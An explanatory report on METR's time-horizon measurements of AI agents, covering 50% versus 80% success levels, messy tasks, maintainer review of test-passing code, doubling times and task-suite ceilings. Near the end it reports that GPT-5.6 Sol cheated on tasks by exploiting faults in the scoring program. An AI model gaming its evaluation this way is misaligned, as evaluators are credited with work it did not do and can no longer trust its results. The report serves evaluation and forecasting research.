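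| Success level | Horizon with *b* = 0.6 | Horizon with *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 256 minutes | 342 minutes |
| 80% | 52 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 20 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99% | 76 seconds | 35 seconds |

The flatter curve in the last column has a 50% horizon a third longer, but its 80% horizon is almost the same because the two curves nearly coincide on tasks of about an hour. The 80% horizon can therefore remain measurable after the 50% horizon has passed a suite's ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is at TH1.1's 16-hour ceiling, but its 80% horizon is well below that. Errors on the longest tasks can still affect the 80% horizon by changing the curve's slope.

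The 80% horizon is more sensitive than the 50% horizon to failures on easy tasks, which is why Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled when METR counted the model's failures on short tasks as successes.

### Is the gap widening?

In METR's published figures, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon grew from o3 in 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The ratio for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 is lower, but it is only a minimum because METR gave that model's 50% horizon as "at least" 16 hours.

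| Model | Suite and date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TH1.0 | 36 s | 10 s | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | TH1.1, February 2026 | 4 min | 37 s | About 6 |
| o3 | TH1.0, 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.0, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
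| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | TH1.1, May 2026 | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5.2 |

All of these except the last predate METR's correction of 3 March 2026. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, released about seven months apart, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only a third. A forecaster using just those two models would get a doubling time of 4.4 months at 50% and 17 months at 80%.

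Most of the difference may then have disappeared with Claude Mythos Preview. In the roughly one year between o3 and that model, the 50% horizon grew at least tenfold and the 80% horizon about ninefold. The o3 figures use TH1.0 and the Mythos Preview figures use TH1.1, so neither growth rate is exact, but the two are close if Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon is not far above 16 hours.

Much of the widening between the 50 and 80 percent horizons was probably an artefact. A mistake in METR's fitting program made its curves too flat, which exaggerated the gap. Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks also flattened its curve, and without them the ratio between its horizons would have fallen by more than half. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all AIs predicted results better than METR's separate slopes, and a single slope makes the ratio the same for every AI. The data therefore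 give little reason to believe that Claude Opus 4.5 really had a gap twice as large as GPT-5's.

METR describes the trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons as "very similar". The figures above support this over a year or more, but not over six months. METR calculates both horizons from the same two numbers for each model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements of progress would be. It does show that the slope hasn't drifted much over the long run.

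If the slope stays constant, raising the bar from 50% to 80% delays a forecast by a fixed time. The 2.31 doublings between the two horizons take about nine months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 16 months if it doubles every seven. Measured horizons roughly fit the shorter delay. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on TH1.1 (January 2026, before the correction). Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about three hours roughly eight months later.

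### Why METR reports 50% and not 99%

METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. It also says the results would depend more on choices of method and on faulty tasks.

On the example curve, doubling the length of a task at the 50% horizon lowers the success rate from 50% to 35%, which is easy to detect. At the 99% horizon, the same doubling lowers it only from 99% to about 98%. To estimate the horizon equally precisely from tasks near it, METR would need about 1.6 times as many independent results at 80% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%.

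Faulty tasks also distort the horizon more at high success levels. If the scoring program for 2% of tasks rejected every correct answer, no AI could succeed more than 98% of the time, so none would have a 99% horizon. The same fault would shorten the 50% horizon by only about 5%.

The 50% horizon also depends less than the 80% horizon on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks of a given length are easier than average and half are harder, by 2 on the log-odds scale. An AI with an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty would solve 97% of the easier ones and 35% of the harder ones, or 66% overall. An AI with a 50% chance on the average task would solve 88% and 12%, which is still 50% overall. Two analysts can therefore agree on an AI's 50% horizon but get very different 80% horizons if one means a task of average difficulty and the other means a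 task picked at random. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model uses a task picked at random.

METR's 80% figures are also disputed. Jonas Moss's independent reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims in its full title that they are "an order of magnitude off".

METR expects horizons at higher success levels to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on the success curve where it fits worst, on very short tasks that strong models sometimes fail. If an AI fails 2% of tasks through careless mistakes, regardless of their length, its 50% horizon could double many times and it would still have no 99% horizon.

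### What critics want to know instead

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call METR's combination of duration and accuracy arbitrary. They argue that someone could assemble one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that takes people 30 seconds on average and another that takes 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might get half right on each. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then depend on which tasks METR happened to choose.

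Marcus and Davis's objection is about the choice of tasks, so raising the bar to 80% wouldn't answer it. Human time predicts AI success well on most of METR's suite, which weakens their argument. But GPT-4, the model they chose, has a time horizon of four minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian later found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. This makes GPT-4 one of the models for which the objection is strongest.

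They also object that the chart doesn't identify which questions a computer can answer reliably. GPT-5's results support them. Its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes doesn't distinguish the third of tasks it always solves from the third it never solves, and an 80% horizon wouldn't either. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, acknowledged this problem. It noted that AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant, although they succeeded on almost all of the shortest tasks.

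### Choosing a bar for a forecast

How reliable an AI must be depends on how much it costs to check its work. Suppose a person can do a job in time *T*, or let an AI try and then spend time *c* checking the result. If the AI fails, with probability 1 − *p*, the person does the job after all. Leaving out the time spent giving instructions, delegating saves time when:

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *T* < *T*, or *c* < *p* × *T*

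For a four-hour job, an AI that succeeds half the time is worth using if checking its work takes less than two hours. At 80% success, the limit is 3 hours 12 minutes. A programmer whose tests catch most mistakes in minutes can benefit from an AI that succeeds well under half the time, but an accountant who has to redo most of the work to check it needs a much higher success rate.

A company that gives an AI 200 jobs a week and doesn't check the results would receive about 40 wrong ones at an 80% success rate and two at 99%. Neither METR's 50% horizon nor its 80% horizon shows when AI will be ready for such work, so a forecaster would do better to ask about error rates in the particular job.

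The 50% horizon is the natural choice for questions about the pace of progress or which model is ahead, as long as it stays below the ceiling of METR's task suite. The 80% horizon suits forecasts about delegating work that someone will review, and it can replace the 50% figure when models reach that ceiling. Both the Metaculus question about a three-hour horizon and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel use 80%.

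News reports often leave out the success level. Faisal (2026) gives none in the headline of his article on METR's November 2026 update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. He cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about eight hours if the gap is fivefold, or under four hours if it is as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's. The answer to a forecasting question about when AI can do "a week's work" could therefore be "already" at 50% success, while the 80% horizon is still several doublings short.

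The wording should also specify how to calculate success. METR's horizons come from a fitted curve, which can differ from the share of tasks of a given length that a model solved. Cotra observed that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 long software tasks at least some of the time. That is a looser standard than either horizon, since one success in six attempts would count. The question could instead ask for the success rate at a fixed task length, which is how OpenAI reports its agents' results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also lists a 35% success rate for tasks of four to eight hours.

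A forecasting question should name METR's data file as its source, because values on a logarithmic chart are easy to misread. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, nearly an hour more than METR's figure. A usable question might be: "Will METR's published data give any AI model an 80% horizon of at least eight hours on TH2, as of 31 March 2027?" Its rules would also need to cover figures that METR publishes only as lower bounds, since "at least ten hours" could settle the question as yes, but "at least six hours" would leave it unsettled.

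## How do AI agents fare when the task is messy?

At both the 50% and 80% success thresholds, a program decides whether an AI has completed a task in METR's suite. At work, a person usually decides, and may reject an answer for reasons nobody wrote down. METR has tested AI agents on messier work several times since 2025, and they generally did worse on it. Forecasters disagree about whether this only delays the dates they predict or makes the trend misleading.

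### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, they noted that its tasks involve no coworkers and are scored automatically. Answers must therefore be in a form that a program can read, which leaves little room for judgement. They also noted that few tasks require the AI to ration a limited resource, and that a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, as a blunder in chess can. The files and programs stay the same unless the AI changes them, whereas a company's staff keep editing shared code.

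METR's tasks also need little context, the knowledge experienced employees have that isn't in the instructions. Someone who maintains a software package can guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, find the right part of the code quickly, and judge whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR wrote its tasks so that nobody would need such knowledge, and checked that a person could complete each one from the instructions.

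This matters more as tasks get longer. METR noted in January 2026 that most months-long human tasks require collaboration, while all of METR's own tasks are self-contained. Lee adds in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs to be done. Witkin quotes METR's own list to argue that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic, and concludes that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

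### Rating tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much these differences matter. Two contractors and a researcher labelled METR's longer tasks, those from HCAST and RE-Bench, for 16 properties that make real work harder. Examples include whether the task takes place in a changing environment, whether an early mistake could permanently lower the score, and whether the AI has any way to check its answer before submitting it. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has.

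The tasks scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness on average, and none scored above 8. By comparison, Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Kwa and colleagues then compared each task's success rate with the rate expected from its length alone. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that held for a research paper with a messiness score of 9, nearly six points above the average, an AI with a 50% chance on a task of the same length and average messiness would almost never succeed. But no task in the data was that messy, and the researchers used this linear estimate only to give a rough idea of the size of the effect.

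On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is the main evidence that messiness lowers horizons without slowing their growth. But even the messier half was tidy compared with most research, and few short tasks had high messiness scores. Kwa and colleagues also picked properties that they expected to trouble the AIs of the time, so the scores may predict later models' results less well.

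Making a task messier for people doesn't always make it harder for an AI. In one HCAST task, the AI has to find a fact in a folder of documents. METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and gave a vaguer prompt. The time humans needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded more often, with its success rate rising from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentions an "AR report", while the file's real name contains "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without that clue, it searched more widely and found the document more often.

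Kwa and colleagues gave three AIs real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and the code's maintainers graded the results by hand. One issue asked for simple comments in ten files. This took a maintainer less than five minutes, while a person hired for the task who didn't know the code needed about an hour and a half. The AIs never completed it in about 30 attempts.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't usable

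In August 2025, METR compared two ways of judging the same work. Algorithmic scoring uses an automatic check, such as software tests, while in holistic scoring an expert reviews whether the work could be used as it stands. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, or 1.3 hours on average. The agent saw each task's description but not the tests that a maintainer had written for it.

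The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, each for a different task, and found that none could go into the project without more work.

| Fault | 4 submissions that passed the tests | 11 submissions that failed them |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 100% | 91% |
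| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 50% | 64% |

Every submission had at least three of the five faults. Passing the tests made little difference to any fault except the first, so the tests measured only whether the code worked. The difficulty of the coding doesn't explain the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on TH1.0, and METR considered a 38% success rate on 1.3-hour tasks to be about what you'd expect from that horizon.

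Only four of the reviewed submissions had passed the tests, so the comparison is small. None of 15 submissions was usable, but the true share could still be nearly one in five. A reader commenting on *METR Research Update*, a forum post about the study, advised against taking the exact numbers seriously and called for a replication. METR also used fairly simple agent software, and both projects have stricter standards than many others.

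Both kinds of scoring also leave out partial progress. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four working submissions acceptable, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do such a task from scratch. These submissions are complete successes under algorithmic scoring and failures under holistic scoring, although a company might be glad to have two thirds of a job done. The estimates are rough because METR's staff made them, not the projects' maintainers.

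### What maintainers rejected

METR carried out a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, this time with real maintainers as reviewers. Pull requests (PRs) are proposed changes to a project's code, which a maintainer merges into the main version if they accept them. SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, uses old pull requests from real projects and scores an AI's version with tests.

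Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, mixed with 47 that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AIs. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written pull requests, so METR treated 68% as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach and scored the models relative to it. A model with 34% of its pull requests accepted would score 50%.

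Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests. Some rejected changes were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the original problem or broke other code.

METR didn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises after a reviewer comments. METR thought better prompts might fix many of the faults.

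METR also calculated time horizons from the results, using SWE-bench's own estimates of how long the tasks take. These horizons are on a different scale from those on TH1.0 or TH1.1.

| Model | 50% horizon, judged by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old version) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
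| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR says that grading with tests overstates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon by a factor of about seven. It calls the difference in level its most robust finding about horizons, but the size of the difference is less certain.

METR doesn't mention adjusting its horizon calculation for the 32% of human pull requests that the maintainers rejected. If it made no adjustment, some of the difference comes from strict reviewers. The estimated task times also seem too short for easy tasks. Kwa and colleagues counted SWE-bench tasks rated at under 15 minutes as 3.9 minutes each, but four of them took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks rated at one to four hours took about as long as estimated.

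These six timings allow a rough conversion to baseliners' time, using a straight line between the two groups on a logarithmic scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon would then be about 90 minutes when tests judge the work and 45 minutes when maintainers do, so the factor of seven would shrink to about two. Six timings are too few for a reliable correction, but they show that the factor depends on who does the timing.

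### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026 went beyond code review to include tasks for which no tests could exist. Newsroom America, which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

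METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but the same article reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article doesn't define the bar, so a design may be able to pass it without being good enough for METR to use. On that reading, the newest models are close to acceptable and much better than those of 2025, but they haven't yet produced a design that METR would want to run.

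The article gives no success rates for either task, so the results can't be converted into a horizon or compared with the models' results on code. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written about the limits of AI, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

### Does training favour work that a program can check?

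AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This takes a very large number of scores, which are easy to get when a program can run tests on code or check the answer to a maths problem, but hard or slow to get when nobody can tell for years whether a choice was right, as with a new research direction.

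*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* pointed out in 2025 that all of METR's tasks were automatically scorable, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. If this is right, METR's suite contains the kind of work on which AI improves fastest, and its time horizon overstates progress on other work. Naam similarly argues that benchmarks in general favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to judge them.

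METR has given the same warning about other measurements. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index behind this estimate measures tasks that are easy to verify and might overstate the improvement.

The code reviews fit this explanation, because the agents often failed on documentation and readability, which tests don't measure. But they also fit the simpler explanation that an agent given one attempt and little guidance may not know what a project's maintainers expect, however its developer trained it.

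METR's task results don't settle the matter either. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether various task properties explain which tasks AI agents do well. It found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, which its author attributes mostly to the limits of the method and data. METR's tasks are poorly suited to testing the effect of automatic checks, because nearly all of them have one.

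Comparing benchmarks would be more informative. Agents do better on MirrorCode, another programming benchmark, than on TH1.1. In a quote in the same post, METR speculates that this is because MirrorCode's tasks come with a precise specification that a program can check, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both. These causes are hard to separate, since tasks that a program can check are also the easiest to train on.

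The gap could narrow if AI models learned to judge messy work well enough to provide the scores themselves. METR raised this possibility in August 2025 and said it would make the gap less likely to be a fundamental barrier. The philosophy task in the November 2026 update tests a closely related skill. If models are worse than people at scoring arguments, training another model on their scores could teach it to write arguments that seem good to an AI judge but don't convince a careful reader. Newsroom America didn't report how far behind people the models were, though, and judging code may be easier than judging philosophy.

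### Does a constant gap matter?

Defenders of the chart can accept that agents do worse on messy work and still trust the trend. If messiness shortens every horizon by the same factor, it only moves forecast dates back, as human times that are all too long by the same factor would. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Halving the starting horizon delays the date agents reach a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

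The table applies this reasoning to Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon (TH1.1, March 2026), assuming it doubles every four months. The gaps of two and seven come from the two estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 above, as nobody has measured the gap for Claude Opus 4.6. The six-month doubling time in the last two rows is invented.

| What counts as success, and how fast the horizon grows | Months until a one-month horizon (167 hours) |
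|---|---|
| Passing automatic checks | 15 |
| Usable work, always 2 times shorter | 19 |
| Usable work, always 7 times shorter | 26 |
| Usable work, 2 times shorter now, doubling every six months | 29 |
| Usable work, 7 times shorter now, doubling every six months | 40 |

A constant gap delays the forecast by 4 to 11 months, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most forecasts. If the usable horizon also grows more slowly, the delay is 14 to 25 months and increases with task length.

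The evidence on whether the gap is constant is weak. Models progressed equally on METR's messier and tidier tasks up to 2025, which supports a constant gap. So does the improvement in evaluation design during 2026, although it can't be measured in doublings. METR's March study also found that most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so models are improving at things that tests don't measure.

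However, the models' scores from maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. METR considers this only suggestive. The difference shrank to about 4 points a year, well within the margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available when released. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, scores from maintainers rose faster than test scores.

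The gap between the test-judged and maintainer-judged horizons in the earlier table also seems to be widening, but the trend is uncertain. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about 15 months apart, the horizon grew about twelvefold when judged by tests and only fourfold when judged by maintainers. METR's confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months longer for maintainers to 2 months shorter, and METR warns readers not to draw conclusions from it. SWE-bench also has few tasks short enough to measure a two-minute horizon.

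It is therefore reasonable to assume a constant gap when forecasting a year or two ahead, but METR's data can't confirm that assumption. The models reviewed in March were all from 2024 and 2025, and the gap could have widened since then if companies have relied more on training with automatic checks.

A forecaster who cares about usable work could instead ask what share of an AI's test-passing pull requests maintainers would merge. That question would be harder to settle than one about METR's horizon, because the answer could depend on who reviews the work. The maintainers in the March study rejected nearly a third of the human work that their own projects had accepted. When METR graded work on its own repository, the scores of different maintainers had a correlation of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for hired contractors. The rules would have to specify the reviewers. They would also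 have to include human-written pull requests for comparison, because maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes more of the code they review.

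## How fast is the horizon doubling, and can the tasks still show it?

The faster the horizon doubles, the less a given gap between test scores and usable work delays a forecast. METR has published doubling times from about three months to about seven, which differ mainly because they cover different models and tasks. Since May 2026, METR's older tasks have been too easy to measure the strongest models well.

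### Doubling times from 89 to 207 days

METR gets its doubling times from a straight line through the record-setting models, much as the AI Digest survey does. A doubling time converts into yearly growth as follows:

growth per year = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

A horizon that doubles every 131 days doubles about 2.8 times in a year, which makes it about 7 times as long. The last column of the table extends each trend for two years from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours (TH1.1, March 2026).

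| Doubling time | Models in the fit | Suite and date | Growth per year | 12-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | TH1.0, March 2025 | 3.4 times | 138 hours |
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1.0 for the oldest models, January 2026 | 3.6 times | 158 hours |
| 165 days | Since 2023 | TH1.0, January 2026 | 4.6 times | 256 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | TH1.1, January 2026 | 6.9 times | 574 hours |
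| 109 days | Since 2024 | TH1.0, January 2026 | 10 times | 1,250 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | TH1.1, January 2026 | 17 times | 3,630 hours |
| About 3.6 months | Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | TH1.1 and TH2, November 2026 | 10 times | 1,220 hours |

The 207-day doubling time comes from Kwa and colleagues, and METR usually rounds it to seven months. METR published the five January figures together when it released TH1.1. The 3.6-month figure is second-hand, since Faisal took it from The Information's coverage of METR's November update.

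After two years, the horizon would be slightly less than a working month if it doubled every 196 days, but nearly 22 working months, or 23 times as long, if it doubled every 89 days. Both doubling times come from the same announcement but cover different years, so "METR's doubling time" is ambiguous without the years it covers.

Some news coverage mixes up METR's doubling times. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America and Faisal both write that it showed one every four months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR later found for models released since 2023. Readers of either article would think the pace had barely changed by November 2026, although the published doubling time had fallen by almost half.

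METR's correction of 3 March 2026 came after the January figures and would slightly lengthen the shortest doubling times. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or six doublings. Cutting the newest horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, so a doubling time of 89 days would become roughly 94 days.

### How the starting year changes the result

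The horizon grew unevenly. This table uses METR's TH1.1 values from January 2026 and compares only the first and last model of each period, so the doubling times are rough.

| Period | Rise in the 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 27 months |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (May 2024 to February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | 2.6 months |
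| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 3.7 months |

A trend line that starts in 2024 gives the shortest doubling time because it leaves out the slow year after GPT-4 and begins just before the steepest rise. Starting in 2023 includes both periods and gives a longer doubling time. Neither choice is wrong, but anyone who picks the starting year after seeing the chart can get a doubling time of either three months or more than four.

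The horizon rose fastest between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it crossed nearly all of the range from 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in this range are barely harder for AI, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 probably comes from measuring progress by task length.

The confidence intervals for the doubling time clearly support an acceleration only on the newer suite, TH1.1. On TH1.0, the interval was 162 to 223 days for the whole period and 129 to 211 days for models since 2023, so the two overlap heavily. On TH1.1, the interval for models since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, just below the whole-period interval from TH1.0. METR gave no intervals for the fits that start in 2024, which use the fewest models.

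### Fitting only the record-setters

On TH1.0, 17 of the 33 measured models set records, as did 11 of 14 on TH1.1. Fitting the trend line only to these models makes sense for measuring how good the best AI is, because otherwise a company could make progress look slower by releasing many small, cheap models.

Fitting the line only to record-setting models also favours overestimates. Suppose two models have the same true horizon of four hours, and METR measures one at three hours and the other at five. If the existing record is 3.5 hours, only the five-hour result enters the line, so the line is somewhat too high.

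The measurement error in record time horizons has grown. On TH1.1 (January 2026), the upper limit of o3's interval was 1.7 times its central estimate, and GPT-5's was 2.2 times. Claude Opus 4.6's was 5.5 times as of April 2026. Luck can therefore inflate later records more than earlier ones, which makes the trend line too steep and the doubling time too short. If the error had stayed the same size, every record would be too high by about the same proportion, and the doubling time wouldn't be affected. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the growing error shortens the doubling time.

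Gaps in METR's coverage can instead make progress look slower than it was. If a model that METR never tested was the first to reach ten hours, the chart shows that horizon only when a later model that METR did test reaches it.

### When a new suite looks like a new pace

In January 2026, METR measured the same models on TH1.0 and TH1.1, so differences between their horizons on the two versions don't reflect progress in AI. All values are in minutes.

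| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

TH1.1 lowered the horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out a little over two years apart. Between them, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on TH1.0, or once every 4.8 months, and 6.5 times on TH1.1, or once every 3.8 months.

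METR estimated that progress since 2023 was 20% faster on TH1.1 than on TH1.0. It noted that the new doubling time of 131 days was within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but that this was less reassuring than it seems. The interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1.1 kept 155 of TH1.0's 170 tasks, so the two estimates should agree more closely. METR attributed the difference to having added tasks without strict selection criteria.

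The long-run trend changed much less. METR combined the suites, using TH1.0 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because it hadn't measured them on TH1.1. The doubling time was 196 days before and after the change, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well. Moving one model by half a doubling has little effect on a trend that covers about 13 doublings.

Linking results from an old task suite to a new one gets harder over time because old models become unavailable. METR measured only 14 of its 33 models again for TH1.1. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some needed different agent software, and others had been too weak at release to affect the trend. METR ran o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with its old evaluation software just before OpenAI withdrew them. Without models measured on both suites, nobody can separate a change in the tasks from a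 change in the models.

The estimated doubling time depends more on the task suite and the starting year than on the human completion times. Changing the human times moved the estimate by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Changing the suite moved it by about 20%, and starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cut it by more than half.

### Why the estimates spread out near the ceiling

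If a model usually succeeds on almost every task in a suite, its success curve reaches 50% only at lengths beyond the longest tasks.

Suppose a suite's longest tasks are ten 16-hour tasks, and a model passes 90% of the one-hour tasks. A straight line on the log-odds scale through that success rate and the model's success rate on the 16-hour tasks gives the following horizons.

| 16-hour tasks passed, out of ten | 50% horizon |
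|---|---|
| 4 | 10 hours |
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 30 hours |
| 7 | 91 hours |
| 8 | About 1,830 hours |

A fifth pass adds six hours to the horizon, and an eighth adds ten months of work. METR's real fit uses many more tasks, so each result matters less, but the pattern is the same. Once a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, the horizon depends on extrapolating the fitted line beyond the data.

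This first became clear with Claude Opus 4.6. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its ability. The interval around its corrected 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the model's original estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. His colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 14.5-hour estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had held the record for only two months, so progress seemed to have suddenly accelerated. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

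The early version of Claude Mythos Preview went further, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR reported this estimate with a warning about higher values on TH1.1. The suite has tasks of up to 30 hours, but too few to test a model that passes most 16-hour tasks.

A lower bound is hard to use in a trend line because the chart shows the same point however far the true horizon is above it. Claude Mythos Preview came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 16 hours, the horizon was doubling about every five months. If it was 40 hours, the doubling time was little more than one month.

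The 80% horizon, which was still below the ceiling, rose about ninefold in just under a year, from o3 (TH1.0) to Claude Mythos Preview (TH1.1), doubling about every 3.7 months. Despite the change of suite and a stall during much of 2025, this is some of the best evidence that the recent doubling time is around four months.

Cheating can add to the ceiling problem, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The lowest must come from counting those attempts as failures and the highest from counting them as successes. The middle figure presumably comes from leaving them out.

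When a model exploits a fault in the scoring program, counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempt out treats the tasks where the model cheated as if they were like the others, although a model may cheat most on tasks it can't otherwise solve.

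These choices would matter less for a weaker model, because many long tasks that it honestly failed would hold the curve down. GPT-5.6 Sol's longest horizon estimate was at least 24 times its shortest. That is a gap of at least 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. One way of counting puts the model slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, and another puts it far ahead of any model on METR's chart.

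METR had expected to run out of hard tasks. In February 2026, it noted that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. TH1.1 added longer tasks, but the 16-hour warning came only 99 days after its release.

Lee suggested adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, which he thought would keep the measure useful for at least a couple more years. That is about right at his assumed six or seven months per doubling, since raising the ceiling from 16 to 160 hours takes 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at seven months each. At 3.6 months per doubling, it takes only 12 months.

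### TH2 and the November 2026 update

Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart still ended with Claude Mythos Preview in October 2026. METR had added that model 196 days before Kinniment and colleagues published results on TH2. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have more than tripled in that time.

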